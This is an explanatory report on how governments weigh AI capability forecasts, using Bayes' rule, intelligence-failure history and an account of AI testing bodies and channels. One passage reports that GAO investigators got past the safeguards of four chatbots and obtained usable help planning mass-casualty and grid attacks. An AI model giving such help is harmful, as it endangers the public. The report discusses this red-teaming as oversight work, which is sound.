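# How governments update on AI capability forecasts, and why warnings go unheeded

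## What it takes for a government to heed a forecast

A capability forecast is a statement of what a technology will be able to do by a given date, ideally with a probability. Governments now receive many such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) from the companies that build the systems, state institutes that test them, intelligence services and independent researchers. Some are also warnings, meaning that they concern a harm and go to someone who could act on it. Most of what scholars know about why officials act on some warnings and ignore others comes from the study of military surprise. Since the 1960s, they have asked how attacks that somebody saw coming could still catch a government unprepared. The basic concepts also apply to AI, though the parallel is imperfect because an intelligence service watches an adversary's preparations, while an AI forecaster mostly extrapolates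 from test results.

### Four steps from forecast to action

To have any effect, a forecast must reach an official with some power over the matter and change what that official believes. The new belief must then change a plan, such as a budget, a regulation or an emergency procedure, and somebody must carry out the changed plan in time.

An invented example shows how a forecast can fail at each step. A state institute tests AI models and concludes that within eighteen months, a model anyone can download will probably be able to take over a water utility's control software and shut off a town's water.

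- **Reaching an official.** The institute sends its report to the digital ministry, which funds it. Water belongs to the environment ministry, and nobody there sees the report.
- **Changing a belief.** The deputy minister for water does read it. She remembers an earlier scare about computer attacks that came to nothing, and goes on thinking what she thought before.
- **Changing a plan.** The report convinces her, but the national plan for water security assumes that such an attack takes a team of specialists, and the ministry will not revise that plan until 2030.
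- **Leading to action.** The ministry revises the plan at once and tells utilities to install hand-operated valves. The legislature votes no money for them, and after eighteen months two utilities out of forty have the valves.

If the attack comes, newspapers will report in all four cases that the government ignored a warning, but the remedies have little in common. For example, a better distribution list would have helped in the first case but not in the last.

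*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a similar chain that Thomas Mahnken drew up for military warning. An intelligence service observes or misses an enemy's action; analysts interpret it rightly or wrongly; decision-makers choose whether to act; and they then act rightly, wrongly or not at all. Mahnken's chain starts earlier, before any forecast exists, and it treats believing a forecast and planning around it as a single choice. For AI it helps to separate the two, because an official can sincerely accept a forecast while her department works from a plan that assumes the opposite.

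### How far a belief should move

Whether the deputy minister responds reasonably to the report depends on how much it ought to change her mind. Bayes' rule, which bears the name of the Reverend Thomas Bayes, gives a standard. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what she believed before the report, and the posterior odds express what she should believe after it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real.

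Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that an attack of this kind will happen if nothing changes, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the institute would have obtained such test results in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 20% of cases where it is not. The results are then four times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds should rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. She would be updating too little if she stayed at 10% and too much if she jumped to 90%.

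The same report should take a colleague who starts at 1% to about 4%, and another who starts at 50% to 80%. All three have responded correctly and still disagree, so an official's final opinion alone doesn't show whether she took the evidence seriously. Further reports count only to the extent that they are independent. A second institute with its own tests and the same ratio of 4 would bring the deputy minister's odds to 16 to 9, or 64%, whereas a newspaper article that repeats the first institute's findings should leave her near 31%. A warning from a source that would have issued it regardless also has a ratio close to 1.

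During the Cold War the CIA tried Bayes' rule on its own work. Zlotnick argued in *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* that the rule suited strategic warning especially well, because the analyst's problem there is to estimate the odds of an imminent attack versus none. In an experiment described in *Theorem for Prediction*, subjects received a scenario piece by piece and judged how much likelier each piece would be under various war hypotheses than under peace. Multiplied together, their answers implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, or 95%, but the subjects typically concluded 2 to 1, or 67%. Part of that gap may be defensible, because pieces of evidence in a realistic scenario overlap and multiplication then counts some of them twice. But subjects showed the same caution in experiments with poker chips, where the right answer can be calculated.

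*Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* records its analysts' reservations about where the method applied. They were least satisfied with their results on the Middle East, the most complex of their three problems. Agreeing on the likelihood ratio is harder than doing the arithmetic, especially for a technology with little history.

### Signals and noise

An official also has to pick out the evidence from everything else she reads. Roberta Wohlstetter described this difficulty in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of the 1941 Japanese attack on the American fleet. She called information that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory information around it noise. The Americans had plenty of signals but had trouble telling them from the noise.

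Copple lists many warnings that preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor. In December 1940 the commandant of naval forces in Hawaii told his superiors that Japan would probably attack first with an air strike on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November 1941 the Navy issued a war warning of a "sudden aggressive move in any direction". It also knew that Japanese diplomatic posts were burning their codes. At 7:02 a.m., about an hour before the attack, radar operators on Oahu detected a group of aircraft flying towards the island.

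Other information pointed away from an attack on Pearl Harbor. Navy analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to strike British Malaya. The Japanese fleet kept radio silence while stations on land sent false traffic. An American intelligence officer took the silence to mean that the carriers were still in home waters. The lieutenant who received the radar report decided that the aircraft were American B-17 bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

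Bayes' rule helps explain the lieutenant's mistake. Aircraft would appear on the screen whether Japan was attacking or friendly bombers were arriving. Because he expected bombers, the likelihood ratio for him was close to 1, and he had little reason to raise his low estimate of the chance of an attack. He needed evidence that would differ between the two cases. He might have gotten it by radioing the aircraft, but he did not.

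Copple concludes that the two commanders in Hawaii had enough information to act but waited for certainty, and that a military plan should never depend on an unambiguous warning. The advice is sound, though Copple compiled the list of signals with the benefit of hindsight. The first step also plainly failed, because orders to protect secret sources meant that the Army's intelligence section in Hawaii never received the Navy's war warning. Analysts face a similar choice to the commanders'. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later study that revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must either alert her superior now or wait until she knows more.

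### Betts and the users of intelligence

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) argued that better collection and organisation cannot cure intelligence failures, because noise is only part of the problem. Evidence remains ambiguous, analysts and officials still disagree, and the reforms that follow each disaster fade with time. Betts also argued that many errors come from dilemmas, so that fixing one produces another. His notes give two examples. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers focused on the latest raw reports and neglected the refined analysis. Before the Middle East war of October 1973, largely the reverse happened, and officials disregarded raw warning signs because the finished analysis made war look unlikely. A rule to trust finished analysis would have helped in the Cyprus crisis but made the 1973 failure worse.

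Betts also attributed the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less to analysts who miss the relevant data. He repeated the point in a later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*: "Failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence." Lack of time is one cause. As a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts could never read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work. He also observed that leaders who are not experts struggle to judge between experts who disagree. Most ministers who receive conflicting forecasts about AI are in this position.

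In *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, Gomez (2025) finds that scholars have no agreed definition of the term, and points out that policymakers are free to disregard an assessment. In 1990 American intelligence correctly judged that Yugoslavia would break up in ethnic violence, but the estimate had no apparent effect on policy, and the violence seems to have surprised policymakers when it began. Gomez doubts that such a case can fairly be called an intelligence failure, since analysts who push harder come close to advocating a policy. This supports Betts on where the responsibility lies, but does not establish his claim about frequency, which depends on which cases scholars have chosen to study.

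### What a list of famous failures leaves out

Scholars mostly study disasters. The possible outcomes of a warning are more varied, and people remember them unequally:

| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials acted** | A crisis for which the government had prepared; seldom famous | A harm prevented or a needless alarm; often hard to tell apart |
| **Officials did not act** | A famous failure, with an inquiry | Forgotten |

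Betts cites Avi Shlaim on the top right-hand cell. If analysts predict a war and the attacker calls it off because he has lost surprise, the prediction turns out false and the analysts lose credibility because their warning worked. For the bottom row, Betts tells of a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. The man reputedly said that worriers came to him every year with predictions of war and that he denied them each time: "I was only wrong twice." He was right in about 96% of those years and wrong about the two world wars.

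A hypothetical example shows how this affects a list of failures. Suppose a government receives 200 warnings over ten years, of which 20 are correct, and officials ignore half of the correct ones and half of the mistaken ones. They have then ignored 10 correct warnings and 90 mistaken ones. A historian of failures will find the 10 cases in which someone foresaw a disaster and was ignored. The historian's list would be the same if officials had ignored only 9 mistaken warnings, but more than half of the ignored warnings would then have been correct, instead of one in ten.

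The same gap undermines many of the lessons that people draw from such lists. Suppose that a junior analyst had dissented from the official view in eight of the ten failures. This would be a reason to listen to dissenting juniors only if they were behind a smaller share of the mistaken warnings. If they were also behind eight in ten of those, their dissent has a likelihood ratio of 1 and carries no information about whether a warning is right. A list of failures provides only the numerator of that ratio, so while it is good evidence of how a warning can go unheeded, it is very poor evidence of how often officials should have believed one.

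Hindsight adds a distortion within each case. Wohlstetter wrote that anyone can see what a signal meant after the event, but that beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings", in a passage that UNC's *Organizational Culture; PROs and CONs* (2021) sets for students. The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) has a chapter on hindsight bias in judging intelligence reports. Zlotnick proposed testing Bayes' rule by replaying old crises with only the evidence available before anyone knew the outcome. This reduces hindsight bias, but it does not correct for selection if the replayed cases are all famous crises.

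### Finer outcomes than "heeded" or "ignored"

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) judges a warning on three dimensions rather than as a single success or failure. The analytical dimension is whether the threat assessment was accurate and timely, the process dimension is whether the warning reached people who could act on it, and the political dimension is how receptive those people were. Each is graded on a five-point scale: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure and complete failure. Ikani applies this framework to three cases.

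| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU before Russia annexed Crimea, 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The grades show that the warnings failed at different stages. British planners had warned of a pandemic for years, but they prepared for influenza. A leaked 2018 risk assessment rated the impact of pandemic influenza at 5 out of 5 and that of newly identified diseases at 3. American agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's network. An FBI agent called the committee's switchboard, which transferred him to the general help desk, and full cooperation came only nine months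 later. In the Crimean case, the warnings reached the EU's foreign ministers, but many officials discounted them because they came from Poland and Sweden, whose ministers had a reputation as hawks on Russia.

Under Ikani's political dimension, a warning can also succeed when decision-makers consider it seriously and dismiss it on its substance, an outcome that lists of failures never include. The idea is valuable but underdeveloped. Ikani grades a warning as a full political success only if decision-makers accept it, and all three cases are surprises that did occur, so none shows what a reasonable rejection looks like. Hindsight may also have influenced the Crimean grade. In a poll of 905 international relations scholars on the eve of the intervention, only 14% thought it likely, so the disbelief in Brussels was not unusual.

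After reading the institute's report, the deputy minister raises her estimate of the probability of a successful attack from 10% to 31%. An attack would cost 1 billion, so the expected loss is 310 million. Valves for every utility would cost 340 million, more than the loss they would prevent, so she declines the full programme. She orders valves for only the four largest utilities, which cost 40 million and avert half the expected loss. If an attack then cuts off a small town, an inquiry will find that the ministry received a warning and largely did not follow it, although her decision was defensible on what she knew. If a second, independent institute reported the same results, her estimate would rise to 64% and the expected loss to 640 million. The valves at the four largest utilities would avert half of that. The remaining valves would cost 300 million and avert the other 320 million,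 so declining them would no longer be defensible.

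## Who tells governments what AI can do

In the water example, the deputy minister had a single report and knew how often the institute would get such results if the danger were not real. Officials who deal with AI rarely know that about a source. They hear about the technology through at least seven channels:

| Channel | What it measures | Who reads it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company briefings and system cards | The company's own models, by its own tests | Ministers and officials in briefings; anyone, in the published cards | Ready by release, sometimes earlier |
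| UK AI Security Institute | Abilities and weaknesses of leading models | British ministers, security agencies, developers | Before release, if the company gives access |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | The same, including foreign models | Commerce Department and White House | Before release, under voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Whether general-purpose models meet the EU's AI Act | European Commission officials | Weeks of talks about access alone, in one 2026 case |
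| Intelligence services | Mainly foreign developers and military uses | Heads of government, security officials | Rarely visible from outside |
| Legislative auditors | Whatever a legislator asks them to examine | Legislative committees, then the public | At least half a year, in one 2026 case |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | Governments and the public | About a year, with shorter updates between |

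### Company briefings and system cards

A developer is usually the first to know what its model can do. When companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release a major model, they publish a system card describing the tests they ran, the weaknesses they found and the safeguards they added. System cards are long and technical, so companies also brief governments in person. In spring 2026 Anthropic briefed the European Commission on the cyber capabilities and risks of its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. Chief executives also have access to national leaders. Euronews (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the heads of other AI companies would join the G7 leaders for a working lunch.

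Governments hear fastest from the company itself, but the company decides which tests to run, which results to show and whom to invite. Its warning can also promote the product, because the ability that makes such a model dangerous to a bank also gives the bank a reason to want it. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said the talks about Mythos also covered whether European companies, particularly banks, could get access to tests of their cyber-resilience.

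### State testers in Britain and Brussels

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in the science ministry in November 2023, partly so that ministers would not have to rely on the companies' own claims. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

Some of the AI Security Institute's results are nearly forecasts. The institute compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On cyber tasks, two recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap holds, an official who learns what today's best closed model can do in a cyberattack also learns roughly what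 open models will be able to do four to seven months after its release, which is the kind of information the deputy minister needed.

The institute's findings also reach people with power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 29 November 2026, its directors wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

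AISI's weak point is access because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, it has no legal power to make a company share a model. The company also controls how long AISI has for testing, since it decides both when to let AISI in and when to launch. Other governments can interfere too. In September 2026 journalists reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. That month AISI disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said he was confident that this would continue, but added that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express,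 *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

The European Commission met the same obstacle earlier in the year. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act gives the Commission powers to demand documents and evaluate models, but enforcement was not due to begin until August 2026, so in May the Commission had to ask for access. On 11 May it welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to do the same for Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about the model and request access, more than three weeks after Dombrovskis had spoken of the briefing.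 The Commission had learned from a briefing that there was reason to worry, but it could not check how much without access to the model.

### The American centre in November 2026

The United States has the leading developers and a much smaller institute to test their models. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and in autumn 2026 took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). People in the field think highly of its technical staff, Transformer reports, but nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to them.

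Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described the centre's condition on 8 November. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials have been reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request.

The centre's budget has not kept up with advances in AI models. Congress gave it $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would double that amount, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. Transformer puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it includes part of a government loan. By its estimate, the British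 institute gets almost six times as much, which implies a budget of between $80 million and $90 million. In October the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

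In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the agency's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the plan was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might now alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right. Before the move, the centre tested Anthropic's restricted models only days before the government acted against them, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Working close to the president's advisers gives its testers a better chance of reaching them, but outsiders would have less reason to trust what the centre publishes,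 if it publishes again. Reassuring results from an office that can withhold unwelcome ones show little, because it may also have found something alarming and not published it.

For now, the centre shares nothing publicly with Congress, the states or foreign governments. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found. This is weak evidence about the quality of the centre's testing, since companies choose what to include, but it does show which institute's work readers of system cards will see.

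### Intelligence services, auditors and an international panel

Intelligence services can study developers that would never invite a tester in, such as a foreign military laboratory. The services send their formal judgements, called estimates, to heads of government and security officials. Most estimates stay secret for years, so outsiders can seldom tell what the services conclude about AI or how quickly they reach those conclusions.

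Their role in AI policy has nonetheless grown. Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States dominant in AI. In Betts's terms, this makes Clayton both a producer and a user of intelligence. He oversees the agencies that estimate what foreign AI can do, and he is responsible for a policy that their estimates may support or undermine. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that such appointments present model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

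Legislatures can learn what AI can do from their own auditors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which usually reviews federal programmes for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, without telling the developers. Its investigators tried to get each model to help plan either a mass-casualty attack or an attack on the electrical grid. All four models' safeguards intervened at some point, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from every model in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

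The GAO needed no company's permission because it used products that anyone could buy. It also had a reader with the power and a motive to act, since Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and has promised an early hearing on AI risks. But the GAO did not release its report, dated 16 October, until 18 November, at least half a year after most of the testing. By then the companies could answer that they had improved their safeguards or replaced the models. *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (International Business Times UK, 2026) notes that OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, though the GAO did not verify this.

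Newer safeguards address only part of the finding, because users can often remove the safeguards from open models. If open models generally trail closed ones by about as much as AISI measured on cyber tasks, then by November anyone could download one about as capable as the models the GAO had tested.

Anthropic raised a more serious objection, asking whether the models had helped more than an ordinary internet search would have. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said this was outside the scope of its work. It also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. Its report is therefore strong evidence that determined users could get past the safeguards of spring 2026, but much weaker evidence that AI makes an attack more likely.

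Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the first full edition, which was published in January 2025. They summarised published research on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, and ran no tests of their own. The field was changing too fast for a yearly report, so the team issued shorter updates before publishing the second edition in February 2026.

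Whichever of these channels officials rely on, they face what the first edition called the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance in sudden jumps, so a government may have to decide on a measure before it has good evidence of the risk. A measure taken early may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if the government waits for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first, which was the danger the commanders at Pearl Harbor faced. The dilemma is most severe when the only available measure is expensive and hard to undo, and milder when a government can buy some protection cheaply, as the deputy minister did with her four sets of valves.

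### When the source has something to sell

AI companies both warn about their models and sell them. An official can allow for this by asking how likely they would be to give the same warning if the danger were not real, without deciding whether their executives are sincere.

Suppose a company would warn of a danger with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not, because a frightening model is also an impressive one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If the deputy minister initially thinks the danger is 10% likely to be real, or odds of 1 to 9, the warning raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. She should take the warning into account but hardly change her plans.

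When a source warns often, the absence of a warning is more informative than a warning. If this company releases a model without a warning, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and her estimate should fall from 10% to just under 3%.

If the state institute then tests the model and gets the results described earlier, which have a likelihood ratio of 4, her odds rise from 1:6 (about 14%) to 4:6 (40%). This calculation assumes the test is independent evidence, but it is less independent if the company chose which version of the model the institute could examine and for how long.

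Anthropic in particular has faced the charge that such warnings are hype. In July 2026, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one expert's view that the company's dire warnings about its own AI were pure hype, and described Anthropic as positioning itself against its rivals as the responsible company. A reputation for caution can be worth money, so the motive is plausible, but it does not show that the warnings are false, and some outside evidence supports them. AISI, which sells no models, found real vulnerabilities in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The GAO got past the safeguards of four companies. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses.

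This evidence covers what models could do in 2026, mostly in cybersecurity and misuse. It lends little support to an executive's forecast of what models will do in two years, which no tester can check. The testers also have interests of their own, since AISI's latest funding came amid growing alarm about AI. But AISI's staff do not earn more when a customer is impressed, and other laboratories can repeat many of its measurements.

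A company's statements deserve more weight when making them harms the company. Suppose the probability that a company reports its own model broke into another firm's computers is 0.5 if this happened and 0.05 if it did not. The report is then 10 times as likely if the break-in happened, so an official who started at 10% should move to about 53%. Warnings can also harm the company that makes them. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, which shows that a reputation for building dangerous systems can lose a company customers as well as attract them. If warnings regularly led to controls, a company would be less inclined to exaggerate, and the 0.6 in the first calculation would be too high.

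### "Already next year"

On 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She now expected this "already next year", about 24 years earlier than the EU had forecast roughly five years before.

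She gave no source. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, asked the Commission for the documents behind the statement and waited about three months for an answer. The Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025).

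On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). More than 200 people had signed within a week. The scientists named the three executives and called their claims marketing, driven by profit and ideology. They also argued that by relying on those claims the Commission undermined its ability to assess companies it has to regulate.

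The interested-source calculation supports the scientists up to a point. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will approach human reasoning within a year, and she judges each executive's statement to be 1.5 times as likely if that is true as if it is false. One statement would raise her estimate to 14%, and three independent statements would raise it to 27% (odds of 3.375 to 9). The statements are not independent, because Nvidia sells chips to the AI industry and all three men gain from the same wave of investment. Her estimate should therefore be between 14% and 27%, which is too low to justify the words "we expect".

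But the letter also overreaches. It called the forecast "inaccurate", which requires separate evidence, because a profit motive at most makes a statement uninformative. The letter also left out Bengio, who had no model to sell and was the hardest of the four to dismiss. His presence on the list means that the Commission relied on more than marketing, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast was accurate, since dozens of other scientists disagreed and the Commission had not surveyed the field.

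How far it relied on any of the four in May is uncertain. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the ICCL later complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the Commission's reply came from ChatGPT. An official may therefore have put together part of the list after the speech to support a sentence in it.

RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that when journalists asked about the letter, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year and was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This claim is much weaker than the one in the speech, and easier to defend. The speech's claim could hardly have been scored even after the year was over, because "approach human reasoning" doesn't specify a test that a system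 could pass or fail.

Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane, quote a similar expectation from the Commission's AI Continent plan in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). The Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Shrishak and Birhane argue that such speculation helps to justify heavy public spending on AI and data centres.

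In the speech, von der Leyen used the forecast more modestly, to argue for a flexible budget. She reasoned that the EU had committed 90% of its current budget in advance and that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next one. That argument holds whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or 2050, so she could have made it without the executives' forecast.

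## How officials respond to new evidence

Over the past decade or so, economists and political scientists have tested how officials respond to evidence. In the most informative experiments, they ask officials what they believe, show them a study's results and ask again. The evidence concerned subjects such as preschools, tax letters and skin cream, so applying the findings to AI takes some inference.

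### Four ways to misread a report

Suppose the deputy minister wants to know when a model that anyone can download will be able to shut off a town's water. Her own guess is 30 months, and her guesses of this kind are typically wrong by about 6 months. The institute's report says 18 months, and its forecasts also tend to be wrong by about 6 months. For a quantity with bell-shaped uncertainty, Bayes' rule becomes:

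new estimate = old estimate + k × (reported figure − old estimate)

k = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (report's error)²)

The weight k would be 0 if she ignored the report and 1 if she adopted its figure outright. Here it is 36/72, or 0.5, so she should move to 24 months. There are at least four ways for her to get this wrong:

| Fault | What she does | Her new estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
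| Updating too little | Gives the report a weight of 0.1 | 28.8 months | 24 months |
| Updating selectively | Gives a weight of 0.5 to a reassuring report of 42 months, but 0.1 to the report of 18 | 36 or 28.8 months | 36 or 24 months |
| Ignoring uncertainty | Gives a weight of 0.5 to a report that is typically wrong by 12 months | 24 months | 27.6 months |
| Overconfidence | Believes her own guesses are wrong by only 2 months, which makes k equal 0.1 | 28.8 months | 24 months |

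If she is overconfident, she applies the formula correctly but overestimates her own accuracy, and she reaches the same figure as if she had updated too little. Someone who sees her move from 30 months to 28.8 cannot tell which mistake she made. A more persuasive report might help if she updates too little, but if she is overconfident, she needs a record of how her past guesses turned out. Vivalt, in *Variance neglect*, notes that some researchers also use "overconfidence" for a tendency to update more on good news than on bad, which this report treats as selective updating.

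### Mayors who acted on research

The best evidence that research can change what officials do comes from Brazil, where mayors have wide powers over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run there with a national association of municipalities.

In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then learn what one study had found by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result generally revised their estimate part of the way towards the study's figure, but about a quarter did not change it. It's hard to say whether that quarter updated too little, because the experimenters did not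 ask how sure the officials were of their first estimates, and an official with good reason to be sure should hardly change theirs.

The second experiment followed 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in Brasília. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about trials of reminder letters to taxpayers. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited were using such letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a mayor's municipality used them by 10 percentage points.

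However, only 38% of the invited mayors attended. If the invitation alone had no effect, the gain across all invited mayors was a little under 4 points. Most of the possible benefit was therefore lost at the first of the four steps from forecast to action, before the absent mayors could be persuaded.

Reminder letters are also cheap, simple and uncontroversial, while acting on an AI warning may require spending hundreds of millions on new equipment. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well, and that mayors might respond differently to sources other than well-known universities and an association they trusted. Their result shows that officials can act on evidence when acting is easy, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to proposals for expensive measures, or to warnings from a company that sells the technology.

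### Good news and bad news

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found that people who work on development policy give more weight to good news than to bad news. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

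Participants considered a hypothetical programme to raise school enrolment and assigned probabilities to its possible effects. They then saw two invented study results, one of which was two percentage points better or worse than the average effect they had each expected, and assigned probabilities again. The researchers calculated k from the change in each person's average.

Participants who received good news had about twice the odds of giving the new results more than half the weight, compared with those who received bad news. Among those whose weight (k) was between −0.5 and 1.5, good news received about 0.17 more weight than bad. But when the researchers kept only values between 0 and 1, the difference fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Only 55% of all values were between 0 and 1. The other participants moved away from the evidence or overshot it, so some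 may have misunderstood the task or had trouble with the on-screen sliders.

Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and found little sign of it, though their estimates were imprecise. The two studies may not conflict, since both are compatible with a small bias, and neither supports the idea that officials ignore bad news altogether.

Policymakers initially expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Under Bayes' rule, this certainty should have made them revise their estimates less. Instead, they tended to move further towards the new results than the researchers and aid staff did. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the groups, but the sample included so few policymakers that they could have missed a real difference.

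In these experiments, good news meant that a programme worked. It is less obvious what counts as good news about AI, because the same result can be both good and bad. If a test shows that a model finds software flaws faster than human experts do, that suggests both higher productivity and more dangerous attacks. An official with this bias would give more weight to the productivity gains than to the danger. If her job is to attract AI investment, she may see even an alarming result mainly as proof that the technology works.

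### When the answer is political

Officials also have to interpret results before they can update on them, and their political views can bias how they do so. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Most people in such jobs prepare policies for others to decide on.

Each participant saw a small table of results and chose which of two conclusions it supported. About a fifth of them read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream. The rest read that the same numbers showed how minimum wages affected the incomes of the poor. The researchers had chosen the numbers so that the quickest comparisons gave the wrong answer. An invented AI test shows how this works:

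| | Completed a step in planning an attack | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| People with an AI model | 150 | 50 |
| People with a search engine | 85 | 15 |

With the model, 150 people completed the step and 50 failed. Fewer people completed it with a search engine, but 85% of that group succeeded, compared with 75% of the model's users, so the model did not help. An official who already believes that AI is dangerous may see the 150 successes and look no further. If the column headings for success and failure were swapped, the success rates would be 25% with the model and 15% with the search engine, so the model would have helped. An official who thinks the danger is hype might then see the 150 failures and look no further. The GAO's test of four chatbots did not include a comparison with a search engine.

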